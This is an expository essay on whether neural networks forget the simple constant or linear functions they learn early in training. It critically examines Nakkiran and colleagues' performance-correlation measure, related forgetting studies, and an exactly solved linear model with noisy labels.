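# Do Neural Networks Forget the Simple Functions They Learned First?

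## The question and the rival hypotheses

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network inputs with known labels, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Early in training, networks often behave like a very simple model. They learn finer patterns later, and finally fit the chance patterns and errors in their training set. Later training might overwrite the early simple function or build on it. The answer bears on the old question of why networks large enough to memorise their training data still do well on new data.

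### Training, fitting and generalising

The usual training procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes one training example, or a small random batch, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the gap between the network's output and the correct label. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum w·x of the input numbers x, Theodosis, in *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, gives the update as

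w ← w − η (w·x − y) x

where y is the label and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The bracket holds the current error. An example that the model already fits therefore changes nothing, and a badly fitted example moves the weights a long way, always along the direction of its own input x. Both properties matter below.

Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong on new examples from the same source. A network generalises when its test error is low. It interpolates when it fits every training example, including any that are wrongly labelled. Experimenters often add label noise by replacing a fraction p of the training labels with wrong ones to see how the network handles them. The overfitting regime is the late phase of training in which training error goes to zero while test error levels off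 or rises.

Large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so a perfect score on the training set is weak evidence that a network will do well on new inputs. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) point out that in most realistic settings, some networks fit the training set exactly and have arbitrarily bad test error. Theodosis gives the extreme case. If SGD picked a random function that fit all the training points, the function's output on every new input would be random too. SGD usually finds a function that does much better, so generalisation must depend partly on which of the many fitting functions it reaches. One candidate explanation is that the network first learns a simple function that generalises, and keeps most of it as training continues.

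### Simple functions come first

The simplest function a network can learn gives the same output for every input. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks tend to start by learning the optimal constant solution, which is the constant output that minimises the average loss. Under squared error, this is the average label. If 30% of the training pictures show cats and 70% show dogs, the network first moves towards outputting "0.3 cat, 0.7 dog" for every picture.

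Rubruck and colleagues base their explanation on deep linear networks, which have several layers but compute only weighted sums. Mathematicians can solve the training of these networks exactly. Learning splits into separate modes, each linking a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs. Each mode has a singular value, which measures how strongly its two patterns go together in the data, and modes with larger singular values grow faster. Rubruck and colleagues proved that, under symmetry conditions on the data, the mode linking the average input to the average output has the largest singular value, so the network learns it first. Bias terms, weights that add the same amount whatever the input, strengthen this mode even when they start at zero.

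Bias terms don't fully explain this tendency. Convolutional networks (CNNs), a standard design for images, still went to the constant answer without bias terms when they trained on ordinary handwritten digits. The tendency disappeared once the experimenters placed each digit class in its own part of a larger image, which removed the correlations between classes. People who learned a version of the task over three days showed the same early response bias.

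After the constant guess, the network learns something close to a linear classifier, a rule that sorts inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. Nakkiran and colleagues found this on several tasks and also claimed that the network retains the linear classifier to the end of training. The network then learns more complicated functions. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study training and not only finished models, collects recent evidence that networks learn differences between class averages first, then covariances, then higher-order statistics, and that the predictions of language models track the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. The paper also raises the possibility that networks favor patterns that occur disproportionately often in the training data, and that these patterns just tend to be simple.

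### What it would mean to forget

Nakkiran and colleagues trained a network on points spread evenly over a disc, with a wavy curve separating the two classes and 10% of the labels wrong. The network first learned an almost straight boundary, then bent it to follow the wave, and finally fitted the wrong labels too. Whether the network had forgotten the line when the boundary changed from straight to curved depends on what one checks.

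Forgetting in the predictive sense means losing correct answers on the original data. The wave agrees with the line on every point the line classified correctly and corrects it elsewhere, so the network has forgotten nothing in this sense.

Another test is to check inputs outside the disc. The straight boundary, extended, gives a definite answer there, but the curved network may give a different one because no nearby training points constrain it. The network can therefore keep every correct answer and still forget the line in the behavioural sense, meaning that it no longer behaves like the line on other inputs. However, the early network may never have behaved like a line outside the disc either. Nakkiran and colleagues note that its boundary may be very complex, and they claim only that it agrees with some linear classifier on the data. A fair behavioural test therefore has to compare the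 late network with the early one, on inputs where both have been measured.

Finally, a network can forget internally, by losing the component that computed the simple function. Suppose one hidden unit computed which side of the line a point was on early in training. If the late network computes the wave from other units and nothing in it still represents the line, it has forgotten in this sense. The unit might instead survive while the output layer no longer uses it, which would be behavioural forgetting without internal forgetting.

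*Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation* (2025) tests for something close to forgetting in this internal sense by joining the early layers of a network from one point in training to the later layers from another. It evaluates these composites on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When the later layers came from epoch 300 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and the early layers from epochs 200 to 300, most composites still classified the training images correctly. When the later layers came from epoch 1,000, accuracy fell as the early layers were taken from earlier epochs, back towards 300. The paper interprets this as progressive forgetting of earlier features, but accuracy could also have fallen because the two halves became less compatible, while the information itself survived in another form.

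Whether a network has forgotten the constant guess depends on the sense of forgetting and on the inputs tested. A fully trained classifier with almost no errors still gets right nearly everything the constant guess got right, so in predictive terms it has lost almost nothing. It no longer gives the same answer to all familiar inputs, but Rubruck and colleagues cite earlier work by Kang and colleagues in which networks reverted to the constant answer on inputs unlike their training data.

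Machine-learning researchers usually use "forgetting" for something different, catastrophic forgetting. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) describes this as a model training on one task and then on a second, after which it can no longer do the first. Even then, forgetting is not inevitable. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) identifies conditions under which plain gradient descent forgets arbitrarily little across a stream of tasks. When forgetting does happen, part of the reason is that the first task's examples are gone and nothing in the new data penalises the network for getting them wrong. With early simple functions, the data distribution stays the same throughout training. The examples that taught the network the line are still in the training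 set at the end, and the loss rises if the network starts to get them wrong.

Networks can forget even when the training data stay constant. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) tracked networks on single tasks and counted "forgetting events", in which a training example goes from right to wrong. Some examples were forgotten often and some never, and this division carried over from one architecture to another. However, these counts cannot show whether networks forget in the overfitting regime. A network that interpolates has every training example right by definition, so any predictive forgetting at that stage can only show up on test data.

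### Forgetting as a loss of self-consistency

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, propose a definition of forgetting that does not depend on accuracy. They reason that a network's own predictions give it no new information, so training on them should, on average, leave it unchanged. Any systematic change therefore means that the update has destroyed something.

To measure this they pause training at step t and make many copies of the network. Each copy receives held-out inputs, draws labels at random from its own predicted probabilities, and trains on them for k steps. Averaging the predictions of all the copies gives a distribution q*_k, which they compare with the original network's predictive distribution q. The "propensity to forget" is the divergence between the two:

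Γ_k(t) = D(q ‖ q*_k)

Sanati and colleagues list settings of 1,000 copies and 40 steps. An exact Bayesian learner, which holds a probability for every candidate hypothesis and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule, always scores zero because its revised beliefs, averaged over the data it predicts, equal its current ones. Gradient descent lacks this property, and they found nonzero scores in every deep-learning setting they tried, including regression and classification tasks whose data distribution never changed.

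More forgetting in this sense sometimes went with better results. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks and ResNets (deep networks with shortcut connections between layers) forgot considerably more than logistic regression and simple multilayer networks, but were more accurate. In small regression tasks, training was most efficient at a moderate level of forgetting.

The definition is useful here because it separates what a learner has lost from whether it is right, while accuracy mixes the two. But it provides weaker evidence about early simple functions than the title suggests. Γ_k(t) covers a few dozen steps from a given moment. It does not compare the network at the end of training with the network at the start, or identify which part of the predictions has drifted. It also leaves out some changes that matter here. Suppose an exact Bayesian learner starts out believing in a line and then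 sees good evidence for a wave. It will stop giving the line's answers, which is a loss in the behavioural sense, but Γ will be zero throughout.

### Four hypotheses

A simple function might survive because later updates don't affect it. In the linear update above, every change to the weights is a multiple of some training input. When a model has more weights than examples, some directions in weight space are orthogonal to every training input, and the components of the weights along those directions keep their starting values. For instance, if the third entry of every training input is zero, the third weight never changes. This is retention through memory of the starting point, meaning the point in training when the simple function is in place. It predicts that test accuracy holds steady in the overfitting regime, at a level that depends on the network's state when the regime began.

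Such memory is fragile under weight decay, a common addition to SGD that multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where λ is a small constant. If the training examples produce no gradient on a weight, it shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^K over K steps. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it falls to a little over a third of its old value after about 20,000 steps.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how long real networks keep this kind of memory. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 many times, varying only the scale of the initial random weights. Under plain SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128, the network passed 99.5% training accuracy at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs left this spread essentially unchanged. Adam, an optimiser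 that adapts the step size for each weight, cut the spread from 26.5 points to 4.3. A well-tuned SGD recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and augmented data cut it to zero and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

A network can therefore fit all its data and still retain traces of its starting point. In these runs, it retained the scale of some random initial values, which is very different from retaining a useful early function. Still, the result suggests that memory is a poor general explanation of good generalisation, since the training recipe that erased it most thoroughly also performed very well on test data.

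Another possibility is that networks retain a simple function because the data continue to support it. Suppose that a line classifies most of the training set correctly. The examples that agree with it push the weights towards it and outweigh the smaller number that push them away. If something disturbed the line, errors on the majority would grow and the updates would restore it. If this hypothesis is right, test accuracy in the overfitting regime should hold steady wherever the network started, and weight decay should do no serious harm. Retention should fail only as wrong labels become numerous enough to cancel the right ones, which in a two-class problem means about half of all labels. The doubt raised in *Position* would even support this hypothesis. If networks learn simple patterns first because the data contain so many instances of them, those instances should keep supporting the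 patterns later.

The clearest way to separate memory from support is to start a network from a bad function. Memory predicts that the network will stay bad, while support predicts that the data will pull it away from that function. But the data's support can disappear, because errors drive the updates and a flexible network can remove its errors by memorising examples one at a time. Once it has done so, the data no longer push it towards the line, whether or not it still follows the line.

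That makes overwriting possible. The loss measures only fit to the training set, so a line that gets the noisy examples wrong has a higher loss than a contorted function that gets every training example right. SGD might therefore replace the line with the contorted function. If it does, test error should rise in the overfitting regime, and the new mistakes should include points that the simple function got right. In the worst case, the network ends up near the random function that Theodosis describes. Flat test error would be evidence against overwriting in the predictive sense, but it would be little evidence about the other two senses, because a network can compute the same answers in a different way.

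Partial loss is the remaining possibility: some components of the early function survive and others do not. Test accuracy alone can hide this completely. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, define the forget fraction F_e as the share of test points that the network gets right at epoch e and wrong at the end of training. Writing L_e for the share that goes the other way, they have

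final accuracy = accuracy at epoch e + L_e − F_e

A network whose test accuracy rises from 70% to 76% may have gained six percentage points and lost none, or gained ten and lost four. Stern and colleagues found such losses across several architectures and image datasets with no added label noise, while test accuracy was still rising. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, bigger versions of one network had a larger forget fraction at about the same accuracy. Random changes in the networks' predictions don't explain the losses, since many of the test images that ended up misclassified had been classified correctly for much of the training run.

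If networks partly lose the simple functions they learned early, test accuracy during overfitting should stay flat or even rise while the network steadily loses points it once classified correctly. But the forget fraction counts every lost point, including those that only a complicated mid-training function ever got right. Lost points are evidence against retention of a linear classifier only if that classifier had them right.

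## The 2019 experiments that found no forgetting

The forget fraction is not tied to any particular simple function. To find out whether a network keeps its early linear classifier, one needs a measure that is. Nakkiran and colleagues built one. They fixed a linear classifier, calculated how much of the network's success it could account for, and repeated the calculation throughout training. The amount rose early on and then levelled off without falling again, and they concluded that the network does not forget the linear classifier. (The conference page for Nakkiran and colleagues lists Dimitris Kalimeris first, so some later papers cite the work under his name.)

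### Performance correlation

The measure comes from information theory. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about a variable Y, in bits. A label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of one bit. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. The mutual information between X and Y is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Conditional mutual information is how much X still reveals about Y to someone who already knows a third variable Z:

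I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Let Y be the true label of a random input, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer. Nakkiran and colleagues use I(F;Y) in place of accuracy. If the two labels are equally common and a classifier errs equally often on both, an accuracy of a corresponds to

I(F;Y) = 1 − h(a), where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

An accuracy of 50% is therefore worth 0 bits, 75% is worth 0.189, 90% is worth 0.531 and 100% is worth 1.

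The performance correlation of F and L is

μ(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

This form starts with everything the network's answer reveals about the label, then subtracts what it would still reveal to someone who already had the linear classifier's answer. What remains is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for. A second form reverses the roles of the network and the linear classifier:

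μ(F;L) = I(L;Y) − I(L;Y|F)

The two are equal because learning F and L in either order gives the same total information about Y: I(L;Y) + I(F;Y|L) = I(F;Y) + I(L;Y|F). This also means that μ can never exceed I(L;Y) or I(F;Y).

In the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Nakkiran and colleagues add a third form of μ, I(F;L) − I(F;L|Y), and explain why they did not simply use I(F;L). If a network gives the linear classifier's answer but with a lot of random noise, I(F;L) is low even though all of the network's success at predicting labels comes from the linear classifier. In this case μ equals I(F;Y), as it should.

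### The two claims

The first claim is that training begins with a linear phase. There is a linear classifier L and a step T₀ such that, up to T₀, μ(F;L) is close to I(F;Y). This means the linear classifier could have provided almost everything the network has learned about the labels. The phase lasts until the network is about as accurate as the linear classifier.

The second claim is that after T₀ the network's performance keeps rising, while μ(F;L) levels off at about I(L;Y) and does not shrink much, even if training continues until the network fits every training example. The second form of the definition shows why Nakkiran and colleagues took this to mean that the network does not forget the linear classifier. If μ equals I(L;Y), then I(L;Y|F) is zero, so the linear classifier adds no information about the label once the network's answer is known. They reasoned that μ would fall if SGD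 forgot the linear classifier while fitting the rest of the training set.

Both claims apply only "in natural settings", meaning the architectures, starting weights and data that people use in practice. Data outside this range is easy to construct. Theodosis describes inputs made of +1s and −1s, with a label equal to the product of a hidden subset of them. If the subset has at least two members, every linear function has zero correlation with the label, so the network has nothing to learn in a linear phase. The number of steps that gradient-based training needs then grows exponentially with the size of the input.

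The published version also narrows the preprint's first claim. The preprint claims that some linear classifier agrees closely with the network's predictions, while the published version claims only that the classifier's correct predictions agree closely with the network's correct predictions. The narrower wording fits μ better, since μ measures only what F and L reveal about the label.

### Four tasks and a random control

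Nakkiran and colleagues tested the claims on four tasks with two classes each. One was to sort MNIST handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. Two used CIFAR-10 photographs. The first of these was to separate four classes of animals from four classes of objects, and the second was to separate the first five classes in the standard list from the last five. In the fourth task, which was synthetic, each input x was a list of 100 random numbers, and its label was the sign of w·x + sin(w′·x), a linear part plus a wave in a perpendicular direction.

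They trained networks with four convolutional layers and two large fully connected layers on the images, and a small network with layers of 256 units on the synthetic task. They used plain SGD without weight decay or other regularisation, and chose small learning rates (0.001 for images, 0.01 for the synthetic task) to see the early phase in detail. They repeated each experiment ten times from different random weights and estimated μ by counting combinations of F, L and Y on the test set.

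On three of the tasks, L was the single best linear classifier, trained on the true labels. On the task of separating the first five classes from the last five, many linear classifiers did about equally well, so L was the one that best reproduced the network's answers at T₀.

Two classifiers can share many correct answers just because both are fairly accurate. To control for this, Nakkiran and colleagues built a null model that gives the true label with a fixed probability and otherwise guesses at random. They set the probability so that the null model carried as much information about the label as L did. The table below shows the share of the network's performance that L and the null model each explained at T₀. The last column is a check on the null model, calculated here from the best linear accuracy a, assuming the null model's errors are independent of the network's. The null model and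 the network then disagree on a share d = 2a(1 − a) of inputs, and the expected ratio is (1 − h(d)) / (1 − h(a)).

| Task | Best linear accuracy | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by null model | Null share expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | about 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Animals or objects | about 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| First or last five classes | about 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
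| Synthetic sinusoid | about 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The paper's main text reports the pair 0.80 and 0.31 for the task of separating the first five classes from the last five, and the published version repeats these figures. The preprint's appendix instead reports the pair for separating animals from objects. The appendix is almost certainly right, because a random classifier with 58% accuracy could explain only about 3% of the performance of an equally accurate network.

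These ratios support the first claim. On every task the linear classifier explained much more than the null model, an equally accurate random classifier, although the gap was smallest on digits, where the null model explained half. But "almost all" is a generous description of a ratio of 0.80. If the network and the linear classifier are both 75% accurate with symmetric errors, a ratio of 0.80 means that they disagree on about 15% of test images, compared with 37.5% for the null model. The network is then wrong on about a tenth of the images that the linear classifier gets right. On digits, the same calculation gives disagreement on about 13% of images, compared with 23% for the null model. So at the end of the linear phase, the network has learned a function that overlaps heavily with the linear classifier but is not identical to it.

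Nakkiran and colleagues measured all these ratios at T₀, so none of them is evidence about forgetting. The evidence for the second claim is the shape of the curves after T₀. The plotted runs last roughly 50 epochs on digits, 280 on animals against objects, 90 on the first and last five classes and 24 on the sinusoid, and Nakkiran and colleagues report that μ levelled off around I(L;Y) on all four. They give no figures for μ at the end of training and no null model to compare it with at that point. A network scores 1 bit on its training set once it fits every label, but the scales on the plots for the three image tasks stop below 1 bit, so they don't show when each network reached that point.

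Two features of the design make it hard to tell whether the plateau came from memory of the starting point or from continued support by the data. Nakkiran and colleagues added no wrong labels to these tasks, so fitting the training set meant learning correct labels that the linear classifier had missed. Later training therefore put little pressure on the network to change its predictions on the points the classifier had right. The experiments also used plain SGD with a small learning rate, close to the recipe under which Das and colleagues later found that networks keep traces of their starting weights indefinitely.

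### What a plateau can hide

Suppose, for example, that the two labels are equally common, the linear classifier L is 75% accurate, the network F is 90% accurate, and each errs equally often on both classes. Then μ can be at most I(L;Y), which is 0.189 bits. Its actual value depends on how the errors of L and F overlap.

| Where the network's errors fall | Share of points that L gets right and F gets wrong | μ(F;L) in bits | Share of ceiling |
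|---|---|---|---|
| Only on points that L also gets wrong | 0% | 0.164 | 87% |
| In a pattern that makes L look like F plus random noise | 1.9% | 0.189 | 100% |
| Independently of L's errors | 7.5% | 0.119 | 63% |
| Only on points that L gets right | 10% | 0.022 | 12% |

The independent case is the easiest to check, using the third form of the definition. Given the true label, the network's answer is independent of the linear classifier's, so I(F;L|Y) is zero and μ equals I(F;L). The two disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens on 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of points, so μ = 1 − h(0.3) = 0.119.

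The bottom row shows that μ can detect severe forgetting. A network would have a μ close to zero if it reached 90% accuracy by learning everything L got wrong and made all its errors on points L got right. If the curves had shown this pattern, the second claim would have failed.

The top two rows are less intuitive. In the first, the network has kept all of L's correct answers, but μ is below its ceiling because L still helps predict when the network is right. The network is always right where the two disagree, but only 88% of the time where they agree. This provides 0.025 bits of information, which is exactly the shortfall in μ. In the second row, L matches the network's answer on a random 81% of points and reverses it on the rest. L therefore adds no information beyond the network's answer, and μ is at its ceiling, even though the network is wrong on some points that L gets right. So μ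 can show a perfect plateau despite a small amount of predictive forgetting, or dip slightly without any.

The measure becomes less informative as the network improves. At 99% accuracy, errors independent of L's would give a μ of 0.181 bits. Even if every remaining error fell on a point that L got right, μ would be 0.169, or 90% of the ceiling. If the network is perfect, F is the same as Y, I(L;Y|F) is zero, and μ equals I(L;Y) however the network computes its answers. A lookup table of every possible input and its correct label would pass the test for every linear classifier.

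Rising accuracy by itself therefore tends to raise μ after T₀. A network that discarded its early function and learned an entirely new way to classify would also have a high μ if it were accurate enough. So the test is evidence only about forgetting in the predictive sense.

μ depends only on a network's answers to inputs drawn from the data distribution, so it provides no evidence about behaviour on other inputs. Nakkiran and colleagues present this as an advantage over measures that depend on how a network represents its function, and for their purposes it probably is. But in their own small demonstration, the network behaved differently away from the data. They trained a three-layer network on points lying almost along a single line, labelled by a linear rule with 10% noise. After a few hundred steps, the network agreed closely with a linear classifier on the data, but its decision boundary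 was far from straight elsewhere. μ also doesn't show whether any component inside the network still computes the linear function.

μ also does not measure turnover among individual points, because each value depends only on how many test points fall into each combination of F, L and Y. The animals-versus-objects test set has 8,000 images, and a 75% accurate linear classifier gets about 6,000 of them right. By the estimate above, the network at T₀ misclassifies roughly 600 of those. If it later classified all 600 correctly but began misclassifying a different 600 of the 6,000, μ would not change.

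The plateau is most convincing where the network stays relatively inaccurate, and the best case among the four is the task of distinguishing the first five classes from the last five. The plot for that task reaches at most about 0.10 bits, or 68% accuracy. If a 68% accurate network made errors independently of a 58% accurate linear classifier, μ would be only about 13% of its ceiling, so a plateau near the ceiling couldn't be a by-product of accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues also chose L on this task to match the network at T₀, so L represents what that network had actually learned. But a classifier with 58% accuracy does only slightly better than chance, so the cleanest evidence for retention is about a simple function that contributed very little, about 0.019 bits.

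### The ladder of larger networks

Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that linear learning is the first of many such phases. Formally, they propose a sequence of increasingly complex functions g₁, g₂, … and increasing times T₁, T₂, …. Up to time Tᵢ, the function gᵢ explains nearly all of the network's performance, and afterwards μ(F;Gᵢ) stays near I(Gᵢ;Y), where Gᵢ is the output of gᵢ. The conjecture also assumes that each function explains about as much on its own as it does together with all the earlier ones. It does not define "complex", whose meaning may depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights.

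For images, they used the number of convolutional layers as a stand-in for complexity. They trained an 18-layer ResNet to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five with over 90% accuracy. This time they added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. They then trained convolutional networks with two, four and six layers to reproduce the trained ResNet's predictions, and used these smaller networks as the simple functions.

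At the end of the corresponding phase, the two-layer network explained 0.68 of the ResNet's performance, against 0.20 for an equally accurate null model. The figures were 0.72 against 0.31 for four layers and 0.72 against 0.40 for six. Each curve of μ followed the ResNet's own performance at first and then levelled off, earlier for simpler networks. The phases were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest two reasons: training a small network on a large one's outputs may fail to find the best simple explanation, and the number of layers may be an imperfect measure of simplicity.

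The paper cites the wrong quantity as evidence against forgetting. It argues that SGD does not forget the simpler functions because I(Gᵢ;Y) remains flat in the overfitting regime. But each small network Gᵢ has finished training before the comparison begins, so its performance on the test set would stay flat even if the ResNet forgot everything. The relevant curve is μ(F;Gᵢ), which the plot's caption also describes as levelling off, so the conclusion may well be correct even though the stated argument doesn't support it.

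A deeper problem is how they chose the simple functions. Each small network imitates the ResNet at the end of training, so it contains only what the final ResNet still does. If the ResNet had learned some simple pattern early and then dropped it, the pattern would be missing from all three small networks, and no curve would fall. The ladder does show that much of what the final network does in a simple way was already there early in training, but a test for forgetting needs simple functions fitted to the early network, as in the linear version of this task.

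High accuracy weakens the test here as well. Judging by their null ratios, the three small networks were about 73%, 78% and 82% accurate. If a 90% accurate ResNet made errors independently of theirs, μ would still reach a little over 60% of its ceiling in each case. Only the gap between that level and the observed plateau is evidence for retention, and Nakkiran and colleagues don't report it.

### The reviews and later work

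The conference reviewers raised some of these concerns. One reviewer of Nakkiran and colleagues asked whether μ would look the same if the network first learned exactly the examples that the linear classifier got wrong. It would not. If L is 75% accurate, and the network gets all of L's errors right and guesses at random on everything else, the network is 62.5% accurate and μ is −0.16 bits. A negative μ means that F and L together give more information about the label than the sum of what each gives alone. The reviewer accepted Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of the measure but still doubted that the observations were new, because earlier work had found that networks learn low-frequency patterns, which vary slowly across the input space, before high-frequency ones.

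A second reviewer wanted to see the curves in settings where the effect should fail, such as a bad starting point or an unusual parameterisation of the network. These would have been valuable, because a measure that levels off in every reported run is more persuasive if it also falls when something has gone wrong. The paper does include an experiment with a bad starting point, but it shows decision boundaries rather than μ curves. The third reviewer found the ladder less clear than the linear result, and called the paper's theorem about a linear model a toy example. The meta-review recommended Nakkiran and colleagues' paper largely for making precise what the meta-review called "folklore knowledge".

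Later researchers have mostly taken up the first claim. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) cites the paper as experimental confirmation that convolutional networks move from linear to more complex functions. It conjectures that this happens because classifiers first exploit simple statistics of the inputs and only later the higher-order ones. Theodosis, in notes from a lecture course by one of the paper's authors, repeats the linear-first result without the claim about retention. The notes do include a classroom example in which retaining the early function hinders later learning. On a dataset with one strong simple classifier, SGD settles on that classifier and then has trouble learning the more accurate rule. SGD has no such trouble on a comparison dataset, although a network could represent both rules equally easily. No independent replication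 of the μ plateau seems to have been published.

Other work suggests that the null model is too weak, because it assumes that two unrelated classifiers make independent errors, and real classifiers don't. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) compares pairs of models on ImageNet. In every pair, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and in about three quarters of pairs this happened on fewer than 5%. The paper also cites an earlier finding that agreement between ImageNet models on which images they get right is about 25 percentage points higher than it would be if their errors were independent.

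One likely reason is that some images are easy for almost any network. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that networks with different architectures learn the same examples first, and that the more powerful ones then learn more. *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) reproduced this agreement across architectures and batch sizes with a stricter measure that follows individual examples. A linear classifier and a late network could therefore share most of their correct answers just because both get the easy images right. But the order isn't purely a property of the images, because Hacohen and colleagues also built synthetic datasets on which the networks no longer agreed, and found that other kinds of learning method could follow a different order. A real classifier of a different kind, as accurate as L, would be a better control than a random one. If it explained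 as much of the late network's performance as L did, the plateau would be weak evidence about linear functions in particular.

Mangalam and Prabhu (2019), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Shallow Learnable Examples First?*, came closer to counting the lost points directly. Working at the same time as Nakkiran and colleagues, they used two older classifiers, support vector machines and random forests, as their simple models. After every training step, they sorted the test examples into four groups by whether the simple model and the deep network got each one right. They did this for a small convolutional network on MNIST and for much deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

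Early in training, the deep networks became much more accurate on examples that the simple model got right than on the rest. The ratio between the two accuracies peaked quickly, sometimes within a fifth of an epoch, and then slowly declined. Even after hundreds of epochs, the networks were still more accurate on the examples that the simple model got right. This fits the second claim of Nakkiran and colleagues, but also the idea that those examples are just easier.

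On every dataset except MNIST, however, the fully trained network misclassified some test examples that the simple model got right. Mangalam and Prabhu call these examples "shallow learnable but not deep-learnable". The deep network might have learned them early and then forgotten them, or it might never have got them right. A count taken at the end of training can't show which happened.

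## A linear model solved exactly, and networks started from a bad function

The plateau in performance correlation is equally consistent with the network retaining its starting point and with the data continuing to support the simple function. To study retention more closely, Nakkiran and colleagues also analysed a linear model simple enough to solve by hand. For each weight in this model, one can calculate how much of the final value comes from the data and how much from the starting point.

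### One signal and many name tags

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x made of d numbers, all but two of them zero. The first coordinate, the signal, equals y with probability 1 − p and −y with probability p. One other coordinate, picked at random from the remaining d − 1, equals 1. Its position is unrelated to the label but can serve as a tag that identifies the example. If d is much larger than n², the n training examples almost certainly all have different tags. With 100 examples and a million coordinates, the chance that any two share a tag is about 0.5%.

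The learner is a linear classifier that outputs the sign of w·x, and SGD minimises the average of (1 − y w·x)² over the training set. The simple function puts a weight of 1 on the signal and 0 on everything else. It classifies a fraction 1 − p of new examples correctly, and no classifier can do better, because the tags carry no information. To fit the flipped training examples, the model has to memorise them through their tags.

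The training loss alone doesn't prevent overwriting here. When p = 0.1, for example, a classifier can put a weight of −1 on the signal, 2y on the tag of each clean example and 0 on the tag of each flipped one. It then fits the training data perfectly but is right on only 10% of new examples. Whether training reaches a classifier like this depends on the initial weights and how training updates them.

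### Where training ends

Every update adds a multiple of one training input to the weights. The total change is therefore a sum of terms aᵢyᵢxᵢ, one for each training example, with unknown coefficients aᵢ. Let sᵢ be +1 for a clean example and −1 for a flipped one, let u₀ and u be the signal weight at the start and end of training, and let all the tag weights start at zero. The tag weight of example i then ends at aᵢyᵢ. Training converges to zero loss, which means that for every example

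sᵢu + aᵢ = 1, so aᵢ = 1 − sᵢu

The signal weight receives a contribution from every example:

u = u₀ + Σ sᵢaᵢ = u₀ + Σ sᵢ − nu

If exactly a share p of the training examples are flipped, Σ sᵢ = n(1 − 2p), and therefore

u = (u₀ + n(1 − 2p)) / (n + 1)

With n = 100 and p = 0.1, training that starts from the simple function (u₀ = 1) ends with a signal weight of 81/101 = 0.802, and training that starts from zero ends at 80/101 = 0.792. The final weight retains 1/(n + 1) of the starting value, about 1%, and the rest comes from the data. Even a start at −1, which gets 90% of new examples wrong, ends at 0.782.

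The tags account for whatever the signal can't explain. When the signal weight starts at 1, each clean example needs a tag weight of size 0.198 and each flipped one needs 1.802, which is enough to outweigh the signal. The model now fits all its training data, including the wrong labels. A new example almost always has a tag that never appeared in training, and the weight on that tag is still zero, so the signal determines the prediction and accuracy on new data stays at 90%.

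The same equations also show that, under full-batch gradient descent, the part of the error along the signal direction shrinks n + 1 = 101 times as fast as the rest, so the model learns the signal first. Starting from zero, the signal weight reaches 0.792 while every tag weight is still below 0.01. At that point each clean example has an error of about 0.2 and each flipped one about 1.8. The 90 clean examples push the signal weight up with a total force of about 18, and the 10 flipped examples push it down equally hard. As the tag weights grow to fit the remaining errors, every error shrinks by the same factor, so the two forces stay balanced and the signal weight stops changing.

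In this model, memorisation removes the errors that hold the simple function in place and the errors that push against it at the same rate, which answers the worry about losing the first kind. The simple function still depends on clean examples outnumbering flipped ones. The signal weight settles near 1 − 2p, which is 0.2 when 40% of the examples are flipped and 0 when half are.

### What the data cannot repair

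With d = 1,000,000 and n = 100, more than 999,000 tags never appear in the training set, so their weights keep their starting values.

Suppose all the tag weights start at 1. Training still brings the signal weight to about 0.8 and still fits every training example. But on a new example, the tag adds 1, while the signal adds or subtracts about 0.8. The sum is always positive, so the classifier outputs +1 for every new example and is right half the time. The signal weight is intact, so nothing has been lost in the internal sense, but the signal is too small to change the output.

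Theorem 1 of Nakkiran and colleagues therefore requires every tag weight to start at a size of at most 1 − 2p − ε, for some small constant ε, so that the signal can outweigh it. Under this condition, and a much looser one on the signal weight, training accuracy approaches 1 and accuracy on new data approaches 1 − p, with high probability. The limit on the tag weights shrinks as the noise grows. A starting weight of 0.3 on every tag is harmless when p = 0.1, but reduces the classifier to chance when p = 0.4.

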